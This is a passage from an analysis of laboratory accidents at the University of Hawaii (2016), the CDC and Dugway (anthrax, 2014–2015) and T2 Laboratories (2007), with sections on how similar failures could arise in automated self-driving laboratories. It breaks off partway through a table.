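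### The matching step in a closed loop

In a closed loop, this failure could occur when the software has chosen an experiment and must either run it or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the expected losses from acting and asking. Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of *c*ʷ, a question carries a loss of *c*ˡ, and the system estimates its chance of being right as *p*. Asking is better on average when (1 − *p*)*c*ʷ is greater than *c*ˡ, or when *p* is below 1 − *c*ˡ/*c*ʷ. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad as a question, the system should ask whenever it is less than 99.9% sure. The rule is weak because the party whose judgement is in doubt also supplies *p*. Brown believed that the wet powder was safe, and would probably have given himself a high *p*. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), AI agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information,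 but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Training improved one model's judgement, so this weakness may shrink.

A system that had learned only from small wet samples might have been as confident as Brown about the 10 gram batch. A better system would have detected that the batch was more than thirty times larger than anything in its data and asked a person. The designers would have to build in that response, because Bayesian optimisation can favour unfamiliar conditions.

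A dispenser that could not release enough ingredients for more than 100 milligrams would have prevented the batch, however confident anyone was. It would also have prevented the 200 milligram batches weeks earlier, and the students would have learned the limit then. Developers are already building similar controls. The laboratory software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) gives an AI agent a list of the light intensities that a reactor accepts, and enforces hardware limits instead of only documenting them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chooses measurements within limits that researchers have approved and it cannot change. A quantity limit would have to cover the total in the room as well as each batch, or the system could make a hundred permitted batches and combine them. It would also have to apply to materials that nobody had listed as explosive, or it would not have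 covered the salt in 2016.

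## University of Hawaii, 2016: weekly reviews did not stop a growing hazard

The PI at the University of Hawaii at Manoa supervised his postdoctoral researcher, Thea Ekins-Coward, more closely than the PIs at Texas Tech, who did not know how much explosive their students were making. He trained her himself, met her every week and planned the equipment with her, but this did not prevent an accident. On March 16, 2016, she had just filled a 50-litre steel tank with hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tank exploded when she pressed a button to turn off its pressure gauge, and she lost an arm. The blast also caused $716,000 in damage and clean-up costs and ruined up to $100,000 of equipment, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Investigation of UH lab blast pinpoints static electricity* (2016).

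The university hired the University of California Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs the work from Ekins-Coward's notebooks and meeting notes, and from interviews with the PI and others. The investigators could not interview Ekins-Coward, so most of what is known about her conversations with the PI comes from him and from her meeting notes.

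### From separate gases to one tank

The laboratory grew a bacterium that gets its energy from the reaction between hydrogen and oxygen and stores a material that can be made into plastic. Since 2013 the group had fed its cultures from separate gas cylinders. The gases mixed on their way to the culture, bubbled through it and left through a fume hood. This mixture was explosive too, but only a little of it existed at any moment. The method wasted gas, so the PI assigned Ekins-Coward, who arrived in October 2015, to develop a closed system.

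Before she came, the PI had sent her a design with one line for oxygen and another for hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Some time after she arrived, they decided to mix all three gases in advance in a single tank, which would save gas and keep the supply uniform. They chose the tank's size by working out how much gas a 600 ml culture would use in three days. That was a reasonable way to size a gas supply, but it did not account for how large an explosion the tank could produce.

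In November they ordered an inexpensive tank made for compressed air. The manufacturer's instructions restricted it to dry air and warned against storing flammable gases in it. The digital gauge they fitted was not certified for flammable gases either. When the tank leaked, an instrument technician at the school replaced its worn seals, assuming that it would hold air. He knew that hydrogen tanks have special requirements, and he told the investigators that he would not have worked on the tank had he known about the hydrogen. He might have stopped the project if anyone had told him what the tank was for.

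Merlic and colleagues found no documented risk analysis for the tank. The two funders, the Office of Naval Research and the company Bio-on, had not asked for one. The Navy office had safety requirements for explosives, but they covered hydrogen and oxygen only as liquids.

### Safety questions and an inspection

Ekins-Coward had trained in the United Kingdom, where researchers routinely write hazard assessments before starting an experiment. In her notes for a meeting on October 21, she asked the PI whether they should combine the hydrogen and carbon dioxide and add the oxygen separately. She had read papers that recommended keeping oxygen below roughly 4 to 7% because of the explosion risk. She asked whether they needed to consider this, and whether it would be safe to scale up if they used more oxygen on a small scale. She also asked whether she needed a flame-proof lab coat, whether the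 laboratory had any SOPs, and whether she should write her own risk assessments.

The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later meeting notes or notebooks. The PI may have answered in conversation, since the notes were for a meeting. But neither of them had a written answer to check when they later decided to put the oxygen in the same tank as the hydrogen. He seems to have cared about safety. Before accepting her, he had asked about her safety responsibilities in a written interview, which the investigators considered good and uncommon practice. A rule that safety questions stay on the agenda until somebody writes down an answer would have added very little work for the two of them.

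The university's safety office inspected the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there, and noted only problems with documentation. Merlic and colleagues, who examined the university's safety programme in the second part of the investigation, report that the inspectors' checklist had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them. They suggest that an inspector who talked to the researchers might have discovered that the tank was used to combine hydrogen and oxygen. The first recorded filling was on February 1, so in January the inspector could only have learned of a plan, but there would still have been time to change it. However, inspectors sometimes came when no researchers were present, and the empty air tank alone would not have revealed the hazard.

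Hawaii's workplace safety agency later said the university's annual inspections were too infrequent for work that changed so often, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. But even monthly inspections would have missed most of the changes, because the researchers filled the tank eleven times in about six weeks. Someone needed to review each change, as chemical companies do in a practice called management of change.

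### Eleven fillings in six weeks

The bacteria stop growing when they run out of oxygen, so the oxygen supply was the most important thing to adjust. As the experiments went on, the team put more oxygen and less hydrogen in the tank. Ekins-Coward recorded each filling in her notebook. The pressures below are in psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and the last column is an estimate of the chemical energy in the tank.

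| Filling | Experiment | Pressure (psig) | Hydrogen (%) | Oxygen (%) | Energy (megajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, from February 1 | 37.4 | 66.3 | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2, from February 8 | 69.0 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3, from February 22 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 90.4 | 61.5 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4, from March 7 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
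| 7 | 4 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 28.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 5, from March 14 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 20.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 79.7 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 5 | 117.3 | Not measured | Not measured | 2.4 |

The increase was uneven. Experiments 4 and 5 each began at a lower pressure than the previous experiment had reached, so anyone who compared one filling with the next would have seen the pressure go up and down. But the highest pressure in each experiment rose every time, from 37 psig to 69, 90, 99 and finally 117. Oxygen rose from about 20% in the second filling to 38% in the tenth.

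Ekins-Coward and the PI discussed the experiments every week, mainly to improve the conditions for the bacteria. They assumed the process was safe because the pressure stayed well below the tank's 140 psig rating.

*Hawaii Lab Explosion Likely Caused by Static Electricity* (Claims Journal, 2016) reports that after the investigation Michael Bruno, the university's vice chancellor for research, said essentially the same experiment had been done 10 or perhaps 11 times before. The notebook shows ten earlier fillings, but no two were alike and all were at lower pressures than the one that ended in the explosion. Even ten identical successes would have been weak evidence of safety, as was Sangji's one earlier success at UCLA.

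### What the pressure limit missed

The 140 psig rating is meant to prevent overfilling. Overfilling was unlikely to burst the tank, because a tank built to this standard should withstand at least 504 psig. But according to Merlic and colleagues, igniting a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can raise its pressure by a factor of up to 20. To keep the pressure after ignition below 504 psig in that worst case, the researchers would have had to stop filling at about 11 psig, and all eleven fillings exceeded that.

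Stored energy is a better measure of how much harm an explosion could do. The amount of gas in the tank follows from the ideal gas law,

*n* = *PV*/*RT*,

where *P* is the absolute pressure, *V* the volume, *R* the gas constant and *T* the temperature. Suppose that the gas was at 25 °C and that the last filling had the same composition as the tenth, about 55% hydrogen and 38% oxygen. Merlic and colleagues also use this composition for the explosion, although nobody measured it.

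1. Adding atmospheric pressure to 117 psig gives 132 pounds per square inch, or about 9 atmospheres.
2. At that pressure, 50 litres contain about 18.4 moles of gas, of which 10.1 are hydrogen.
3. Burning 10.1 moles of hydrogen takes about 5 moles of oxygen. The tank had 7, so all the hydrogen could burn.
4. Each mole of hydrogen releases about 242 kilojoules, which makes roughly 2.4 megajoules in total.

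The laboratory also had a 3.8 litre pressure vessel, in which the PI had taught Ekins-Coward to prepare gas mixtures. The group normally filled it to between 30 and 45 psig with 70% hydrogen, 20% oxygen and 10% carbon dioxide. When that mixture burns, the oxygen runs out first, and the same calculation gives only 45 to 60 kilojoules of energy. At the end, the tank held at least 40 times as much energy as the small vessel.

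Merlic and colleagues give a much lower estimate for the tank, equivalent to 70.5 grams of TNT, or about 0.3 megajoules. They say the energy would be almost ten times greater with abundant oxygen. The mixture they assume has more than enough oxygen to burn all its hydrogen, so the higher figure seems right for the chemical energy. Only part of that energy would have gone into the blast.

If the laboratory had set a limit of 60 kilojoules, about the most that the small vessel normally held, the first filling of the tank would have contained about 15 times the limit. The gauge reading would not have looked unusual, because 37 psig was a normal pressure for the small vessel too. Even with the gauge at zero, the tank would have exceeded the limit, because 50 litres of the group's usual mixture contain about 200 kilojoules at atmospheric pressure.

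An energy limit would therefore have ruled out the tank before anyone filled it. Most of the added danger came from the single decision to move from the small vessel to the tank, which multiplied the stored energy by at least 15. Gradual changes between the first filling and the last then raised it less than threefold. Even 60 kilojoules is not safe for an unprotected person, so the researchers would still have needed a blast shield.

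### Shocks, then a flash

Weeks before the explosion, Ekins-Coward told the PI that she was getting electric shocks when she touched the tank and the small vessel. Other people in the building had also noticed shocks. The weakest discharge a person can feel is about 1 millijoule, but hydrogen in air can ignite at 0.02 millijoules, and hydrogen mixed with oxygen at even less. Any shock she could feel had at least 50 times the energy needed to ignite the gas.

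The PI recommended gloves at all times to prevent static discharges, but the researchers did not wear them regularly. Grounding the tank would have been more reliable, but it would have taken some effort. The paint insulated the metal, and Ekins-Coward carried the tank between gas cylinders about 20 feet apart, so she would have had to reconnect a ground wire at each one.

On March 15, the day before the explosion, she filled the small vessel and pressed the button on its new digital gauge, which the group had ordered in February to track the bacteria's gas consumption more precisely. She heard a crack inside the vessel, and the pressure dropped at once. When she opened it, she smelled burning and found the petri dishes cracked and singed.

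Ekins-Coward reported this to another postdoctoral researcher and to the PI, who had authority over the work. The researcher at Texas Tech, by contrast, apparently kept quiet about Brown's large batches. The PI strongly advised Ekins-Coward not to use the vessel again. But the tank contained the same explosive gases, had a digital gauge of the same make and was also ungrounded. It stayed in use, and the next day she filled it to the highest pressure yet.

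The PI had treated the flash as a problem with one vessel. According to Merlic and colleagues, it should have led to an immediate shutdown and an investigation of all the laboratory's procedures. To explain the failure, they cite research that found people consider a hazard less risky when they have chosen it, feel in control of it and are used to it. This explanation is plausible but general, and the report contains no account from the PI of why he thought the tank was safe to use.

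Even his advice about the small vessel seems to have failed. The investigators found it in the incubator with bacterial cultures inside, at 60.5 psig, above its normal range. They do not say who had refilled it or when. Removing the gauge or locking the vessel away would have been more reliable than telling someone not to use it.

Merlic and colleagues recommend that anyone who sees a near miss, including an undergraduate, be able to stop the work, and they add that the stop may need to extend to similar work throughout the facility. Someone would still have to decide which work is similar. In the Hawaii case, a short list of what the vessel and the tank had in common would have been enough to decide that.

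They also think the accident would have been unlikely if other members of the institute had reviewed the experiment. The technician's reaction supports this. But the second postdoctoral researcher worked in the same room and knew about the flash, and still did not have the tank removed from use. A reviewer probably needed to know about hydrogen equipment and to have some distance from the project.

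### Two explanations of the ignition

The Honolulu Fire Department concluded that pressing the button caused a spark inside the gauge, which was not designed for flammable gas. Merlic and colleagues instead blamed static electricity that passed between Ekins-Coward and the tank when she touched the gauge's metal housing.

The investigators' laboratory tests favour static over a stray current from the gauge as the cause. The thin metal barrier between the gas and the gauge's electronics did not leak, even after the explosion, and an identical gauge showed no stray current. An engineer charged to 4,000 volts could press the plastic button without a discharge, but could not touch the metal housing without one. UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)* overstates these results by saying that they ruled out every other cause. The investigators wrote that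 they could not exclude a stray current from the gauge. They reached the scene 13 days after the explosion, part of the gauge was missing, and the university's lawyers did not authorise them to cut open what was left. The room was also humid, which makes it harder for static to build up.

A certified gauge would have dealt with the spark suggested by the fire department, and grounding would have dealt with the static in the other explanation. But the investigators considered an explosion inevitable because so many things can ignite this mixture. The more reliable solution was not to store the mixture at all, and the second postdoctoral researcher's experiment, running in the same room that day, still drew its gases from separate cylinders.

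### The penalties and the settlement

In September 2016 the state cited the university for 15 serious violations and fined it the maximum of $7,700 for each, a total of $115,500. According to the citation, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, nobody had evaluated the gauge as a possible source of ignition or the tank for use with flammable gases. A settlement in October reduced the violations to nine and the fine to $69,300, in recognition of the university's prompt response. By then the university had set up a faculty-led committee to review highly hazardous experiments.

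Ekins-Coward did not settle her own claim until 2025, for £5 million (about $6.7 million), according to a press release from her lawyers published in Hawai'i Free Press' *UH Grad Student $6.7M Settlement in 2016 Lab Explosion* (2025). The university denied liability. It first argued that she was its employee, which would have limited her to workers' compensation, but her lawyers won a ruling that she was not. The criminal case at UCLA, by contrast, had depended on Sangji being an employee.

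The university then blamed Ekins-Coward for using unsafe equipment. In Stewarts' *UK national who sustained upper limb amputation following workplace injury in Hawaii*, her lawyers say they showed that the university had approved the equipment. This is one side's account of a case that ended in a settlement, but it fits the investigators' finding that she and the PI had chosen the premixed tank together.

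### The matching step in a closed loop

This failure could also occur in a closed loop, where software chooses the next experiment. If an optimiser controls the oxygen content and the filling pressure to maximise bacterial growth, with a limit of 140 psig, and more oxygen keeps improving growth, it will probably escalate much as the Hawaii team did, with every step within its limits. Software could also calculate the stored energy before each filling and block any filling that would exceed a maximum, which would be more dependable than a weekly meeting. But people would have to think of that limit first, and the calculation would be wrong if they fitted a larger tank without entering its volume. The designers would also have to decide what to compare each step with. From the second experiment to the fifth, the peak pressure never rose by more than about a third at a time, but it rose by 70%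 in total. A system that required a review only when the peak was 50% higher than in the previous experiment would not have required one in that period. If it had instead compared each filling with the last conditions that a person had evaluated, and somebody had evaluated the second experiment, it would have stopped before the eleventh filling.

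## CDC and Dugway, 2014–2015: safety tests that missed live anthrax

Unlike the researchers in Hawaii, who never tested whether their tank was safe, two US government laboratories tested dangerous material before releasing it, but their tests could miss live anthrax. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that staff in Atlanta might have handled live anthrax that they believed was dead. In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army had certified as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which had been shipping such samples for about a decade. Neither case led to any known infections.

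The bacterium that causes anthrax can form dormant spores that survive conditions fatal to growing cells. Laboratories use killed spores to develop and check anthrax detectors, because dead spores keep the outer shell that the detectors respond to. Live spores belong in high-containment laboratories with controlled airflow and respirators. Once staff declare a sample dead, they can send it to people without these protections, whose safety then depends on the test used to check that the spores are dead.

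### A method borrowed from another laboratory

On June 5, 2014, a CDC laboratory that prepares for bioterrorism began trying out a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. The samples had to go to lower-containment laboratories for analysis, so a scientist first treated them with chemicals to kill the bacteria. In its internal review, CDC (2014) concluded that the main cause of the incident was the lack of a written plan that senior scientists had reviewed and approved. The students at Texas Tech had also worked without written procedures, but this laboratory belonged to an agency that helps regulate work with anthrax.

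A reviewer could have questioned both the method and the choice of strains. The method came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form spores. The scientist assumed it would also work on anthrax. Published research suggested otherwise, but neither the scientist nor the supervisor knew it well enough. The supervisor had also asked for strains that cause disease, in case harmless ones gave different readings. According to its manufacturer, the instrument could not tell strains of the same species apart, so a harmless strain would have worked just as well, and a failure to kill it would have mattered much less.

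The laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent out anthrax DNA that it believed was free of live bacteria and a recipient found some. It then introduced new quality checks and required the principal investigator's signature before shipping DNA from such bacteria. In 2014 the samples were protein extracts, and staff did not follow those procedures, which applied only to DNA even though the danger came from the organism.

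### A result read too early

The scientist and a colleague checked whether the bacteria were dead by putting a little of each sample on plates of growth medium. The laboratory that supplied the method normally waited 48 hours before reading such plates, but the instructions it sent did not cover this check. After a telephone call, the scientist believed that 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, and over the next week the scientist moved samples to lower-containment laboratories.

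The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, on June 13, the colleague took them out and saw anthrax growing on one. The CDC acknowledged that it would never have discovered the incident if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

Waiting 48 hours might not have been enough either. The treatment had damaged the bacteria, traces of the chemicals on the plates could have slowed their growth, and nobody knows on which day the growth appeared. The released samples were probably safer than the material on the plates, because they had been in the chemicals for a day and the plated material came from early in the treatment. But when the CDC later repeated the full treatment on 50,000 spores, four colonies still grew.

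The CDC's estimate of how many staff were at risk changed as it learned more. The agency first spoke of about 75 people, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Frieden told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 people and later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Door records did not reliably show who had been in the rooms, because some staff had followed colleagues in without swiping their own cards.

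### Dugway's death certificates

Dugway used gamma radiation to kill its anthrax spores, then tested part of each batch for growth. If nothing grew, it issued what staff called a death certificate. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), which examined who was accountable, counts 86 batches certified between 2004 and 2015. In 2015, Dugway used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches it still had and found live spores in 17.

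Samples from the 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. *Opening Statement* (Hassell, 2015), testimony by the Defense Department official responsible for chemical and biological defence, gave a slightly earlier count of 192. Dugway had supplied 86 of these laboratories directly, and some of them had passed material on to the other 106. The count of 194 may be too low, because nobody could retest the 53 batches that Dugway no longer had. The risk was small because the samples were liquid and contained few live spores, but 31 people started preventive treatment.

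The company that reported the live anthrax was competing to supply detectors. The Defense Department had left the certificate out of its shipment to test whether competitors could identify the sample. According to BuzzFeed, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said the company tested its sample only because the certificate was missing. Nearly 200 laboratories handled the material, but most did not check it independently. The certificates had probably discouraged other recipients from making the check that would have exposed the problem.

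Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told BuzzFeed that the other recipients should have tested their samples despite the certificate. Testing would have caught some of the live batches much sooner. But most recipients did not normally handle live anthrax, and a laboratory that grew it from a sample would have had more live anthrax in a room unsuited to it. Testing by a few properly equipped recipients would have been safer.

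### How much a small test can miss

Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of any of the military laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2015). Suppose *k* living spores remain in a batch and staff test a fraction *f* of it. Each spore has a chance of 1 − *f* of ending up in the untested part, so the chance that the test misses all of them is

(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

This assumes that the spores are evenly mixed, do not clump, and always grow if they are in the tested part. If only a share *g* of the spores grow during the test, the chance of a miss rises to (1 − *fg*)ᵏ. The table shows the chance that a batch with living spores passes.

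| Living spores in the batch | 5% tested, all grow | 10% tested, all grow | 5% tested, one in ten grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% | 61% |

A 5% test is therefore poor at finding ten survivors but good at finding a hundred, if they grow. The small sample alone probably does not explain why Dugway's tests missed the live spores. The company found live spores in one small sample from a batch that Dugway had divided among many recipients. Unless that sample was unusual, the whole batch probably contained many more than ten.

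The last column may be closer to the truth. Hassell reported that Dugway began testing very soon after irradiation, which may have made live spores harder to find. Damaged spores may be able to repair themselves over time, and large numbers of dead spores can suppress the growth of the few living ones. The Army could not tell whether the CDC's new method would have detected the surviving spores when Dugway first tested the batches, or whether the spores had recovered in storage.

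No practical test could have guaranteed that a batch was dead. The Army pointed out that staff would have to use up the entire batch to be certain, leaving nothing to ship. Federal rules nevertheless treated material with one living spore as live anthrax and exempted material with none. The certificate stated that there were no living spores, although the test result could show only that survivors were unlikely.

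### Warnings before 2015

A test that often misses contamination can still give a useful warning when it finds some. At a July 2015 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the CDC's Daniel Sosin said spores had grown after irradiation in multiple production runs. Dugway routinely irradiated those runs again. Sosin thought Dugway should have recognised that its method had too small a margin of safety.

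The table supports Sosin's point. If each batch has ten surviving spores and all of them can grow, testing 5% of each batch catches about 40% of the batches and passes the other 60%. Dugway gave more radiation to the batches that failed but could ship those that passed. The Army found that staff could have noticed such trends by tabulating their results, but nobody was reviewing the process that way.

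Other warnings came from outside the laboratory. In April 2007 a research facility tested anthrax that Dugway had shipped as certified inactivated and found live spores. The health department's inspector general found that Dugway's own test had also been positive and that Dugway had ignored the result. In 2010 another laboratory received more botulinum toxin from Dugway than the packing slip listed. The inspector general sent Dugway a letter about each case but did not fine it, reasoning that a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another.

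In March 2014 a Dugway technician sent South Korea a package labeled "4 mL KILLER ORGANISM ON DRY ICE". The technician presumably meant "killed", and the Army treated the label as a typing error. But the anthrax came from the batch that set off the 2015 investigation, and later tests showed that it contained live spores.

The Army found that Dugway's leaders had repeatedly failed to investigate mishaps, and had blamed outsiders or played down incidents in reports to higher headquarters. Hassell told the House committee that reports like the one from 2007 had gone no further than Dugway or its immediate command. After the CDC's incident in 2014, the Defense Department did not order its laboratories to check how they killed anthrax, and Hassell could not explain why.

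Inspections took place every two or three years, and laboratories prepared for them and tended to cut back their work. Inspectors looked at written procedures, buildings and cleanliness but did not review how Dugway produced its killed spores. UCLA's inspectors had not normally reviewed experimental procedures either.

### People or a missing standard

The Defense Department's review, published in July 2015, described an "institutional problem" at Dugway that did not necessarily reflect on any one person (Medical Xpress, 2015). The reviewers found that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient, according to Inside Defense. They also concluded that scientists in general did not know enough to design fully effective protocols, Stars and Stripes reported.

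The Army's investigators, who reported in December, were harder on Dugway's staff. They described a "culture of complacency" dating back to at least 2008, and found evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared important records, including death certificates. They named twelve people who should have done better: five leaders (including two former commanders), four people with oversight duties and three technicians. But the investigators could not identify any single failure as the cause, or say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments.

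There is good evidence that military laboratories lacked a standard for killing anthrax. Four of them used four different methods, and all four irradiated more spores at a time than the published experiments supported. But 17 of Dugway's 33 remaining batches contained live spores, while none of the 63 at the other three laboratories did, even though they lacked a standard too. Dugway's larger production may explain part of the difference, since a treatment that kills the same share of spores leaves more survivors in a larger batch. Larger batches were also a reason to test more of each one, but Dugway tested less than the other laboratories did.

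The lack of a standard probably explains why Dugway relied on a weak test. It is a poor explanation for ignoring a positive result in 2007 or for re-irradiating failed batches without questioning the ones that had passed. At the hearing, Representative Markwayne Mullin asked who was responsible for making sure the anthrax was dead. Hassell pointed to Dugway, the Army and the scientist involved, but no witness could name a person who was accountable for the certificate.

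### What changed

The CDC closed the laboratory involved and, in July 2014, stopped biological material from leaving any of its high-containment laboratories until it had reviewed their procedures. It also planned to make one official responsible for laboratory safety and to have both sender and recipient confirm that material was dead. But within months it disclosed that Ebola material had gone from one of its highest-containment laboratories to a lower-containment one.

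The Defense Department stopped producing and shipping killed anthrax, and in August 2015 the CDC suspended Dugway's registration to work with dangerous pathogens. By March 2018 the department reported that it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations and was working on the other 17. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the department did not yet have a way to measure whether the changes worked.

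The change most relevant to weak tests was the Federal Select Agent Program's policy *Inactivated Bacillus anthracis and Bacillus cereus Biovar anthracis* (2017). A laboratory must first validate its killing method by testing all of the treated material, then build in a safety margin. It must test at least 10% of each chemically treated batch and wait about two weeks for the result. It must also add known live spores to a portion and confirm that the test can find them. The policy does not list irradiation among the accepted methods, so newly irradiated spores count as live unless the government grants a waiver.

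Replacing the dangerous strain would be more reliable than improving the test. *Avirulent Bacillus anthracis Strain with Molecular Assay Targets* describes a weakened strain built to produce the signals that detectors need. Any of these bacteria that survived treatment would be much less dangerous.

How common such failures were is unclear. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the federal programme counted ten cases of incomplete killing between 2003 and 2015, and that auditors found eleven more. The programme's reporting forms had no question to identify such cases. The CDC helps to run the programme, which did not refer two 2014 incidents at the CDC's parent department for enforcement, though it had referred similar incidents elsewhere. GAO described federal oversight as "fragmented and self-policing".

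### The matching step in a closed loop

This failure could occur in a closed loop when the system acts on a "pass" from an automatic check. A sensor reading might indicate that a reactive chemical is used up, and a robot would then move the flask to an open bench. If people do not know how often the check misses a hazard, even a thousand passes are weak evidence of safety, because a missed hazard also appears as a pass. They can measure the miss rate by mixing in samples that they know are bad. A check that misses 5% of bad samples would catch 59 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 catches without a miss are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The result applies only to the kind of sample they used, as the CDC learned when it borrowed a method meant for *Brucella*. The operators should also count how often samples fail the check, since a rise in failures may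 mean that more bad samples are getting through as well. If they add a second check, it should not have access to the first check's result.

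## T2 Laboratories, 2007: ten minutes to stop a runaway reaction

At the CDC and Dugway, days or years passed before anyone noticed a problem. At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, an operator noticed a cooling fault in time to call for help, but the reactor exploded about ten minutes later, at 1:33 pm on December 19, 2007. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, including 28 members of the public.

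T2 Laboratories was a small chemical producer with 12 employees, not a research laboratory. It made a petrol additive, MCMT, from a recipe that one of its owners had worked out in laboratory tests. T2 is still a useful comparison for a self-driving laboratory because its operators ran the reaction from a control room and followed the temperature and pressure on a screen.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) gives the fullest account. The Board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009) transcribes a public meeting where its investigators answered questions. Parts of the timeline are inferred because the fire destroyed the records on site and both people in the control room died.

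### How a reaction runs away

Many chemical reactions give off heat, which speeds up the reaction and so produces more heat. A runaway begins when the cooling can no longer keep up. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Heat removal rises much more slowly, because it increases only linearly.

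The rule gives a rough idea of how long a runaway takes. Suppose the cooling has stopped and the mixture is warming at *r* degrees a minute. If the rate doubles every 10 °C and the ingredients do not run low, the temperature shoots up after about

*t* = 10/(*r* ln 2) ≈ 14.4/*r* minutes.

A mixture that starts warming at 1.44 °C a minute therefore leaves ten minutes to stop the reaction. It warms by 10 °C in the first five minutes, by another 10 °C in the next two and a half, and by another 10 °C in little more than a minute after that. Someone watching the screen would see the temperature rise fairly slowly for half of that time. Engineers make more careful estimates of this kind before they run a process. The university *Safety lecture* (2020) uses one, the "time to maximum rate", to judge how quickly a cooling failure would develop.

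### From one litre to a full-size reactor

T2's owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had both worked in the chemical industry but never with reactive processes. The chemist started from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme and gave off hydrogen. The small reactor occasionally needed heating but never cooling.

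T2 then went straight from a one-litre vessel to a second-hand reactor of 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface. If the two vessels had the same shape, the reactor had only about a twenty-first as much surface per litre. Heat that escapes easily from a one-litre vessel can therefore build up in a large tank.

The laboratory tests also never went above 193 °C, just below the temperature of the worst hazard. At about 199 °C, the sodium begins to react with the solvent, far more violently than in the intended reaction. To demonstrate this, the CSB tested about 50 grams of the mixture in a sealed cell that, like a large reactor, loses little heat, and the cell burst.

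It is unclear how easily T2 could have discovered the hazard. The CSB found no published information on the hazards of making MCMT, although a 1960 patent suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature. Lead investigator Robert Hall said at the CSB's meeting that the only other American producer was fully aware of how the material behaved. The agency spent about $125,000 on its own tests, a large sum for a company that bought used equipment to save money. But one of T2's consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways a process could go wrong, and the investigators found no evidence that T2 did one. The study would probably have shown that the company needed better tests.

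### What 174 batches proved

The first full-size batch, in January 2004, got hotter than expected, and T2 added cooling to the first step. Batch 5 ran out of control, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a recipe to isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully.

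In July 2005, with Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third. The same cooling jacket now had to remove the extra heat, but the CSB found no record of a new hazard analysis. The students at Texas Tech also scaled up without a review, but at T2 the owners were in charge of the process.

Hall told the board that T2 had regained control each time by restoring the cooling, and that the owners "normalized that deviation", coming to treat a warning as part of normal operation. He compared this with NASA's decision to keep launching space shuttles after seals had failed, until the loss of Challenger. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) describes a similar belief that contributed to an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant in 2012. Staff there had controlled earlier runaway reactions by spraying water and thought they could do so again. The explosion killed a firefighter and injured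 36 other people.

By December 2007, T2 had made 174 batches without a disaster, 133 of them at the larger size. This record could not firmly rule out a 2.2% chance of an explosion per batch, because at that risk T2 would still have had about a 5% chance of making 133 batches safely (0.978¹³³). T2 was then making three batches a week, so a 2.2% risk would mean an explosion about every 15 weeks on average.

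The record also came mostly from batches in which the cooling worked. To learn whether T2 could survive a cooling failure, the owners would have had to count the cooling failures, which were far fewer than the batches. They would also have had to check how close each one came to 199 °C, because a batch that peaked at 195 °C and one that never exceeded 182 °C would both count as successes.

### The last ten minutes

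The day-shift operator began Batch 175 at about 7:30 am and started heating it at about 11:00. He probably switched off the heating at around 149 °C, as the procedure required, and the heat of the reaction kept warming the mixture. He probably started the cooling at around 182 °C, but the temperature kept rising.

At 1:23 pm the process operator had a colleague call the two owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to come back to the site. When they arrived, one owner, a chemist, went to look for the plant mechanic. The other, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then out to the reactor. He told an outside operator that he expected a fire, motioned employees to get away and returned to the control room. The control room was only 50 feet away, and the explosion killed both him and the process operator there. It also killed two outside operators as they tried to get clear.

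| Point in the process | What people could see | What could still have helped |
|---|---|---|
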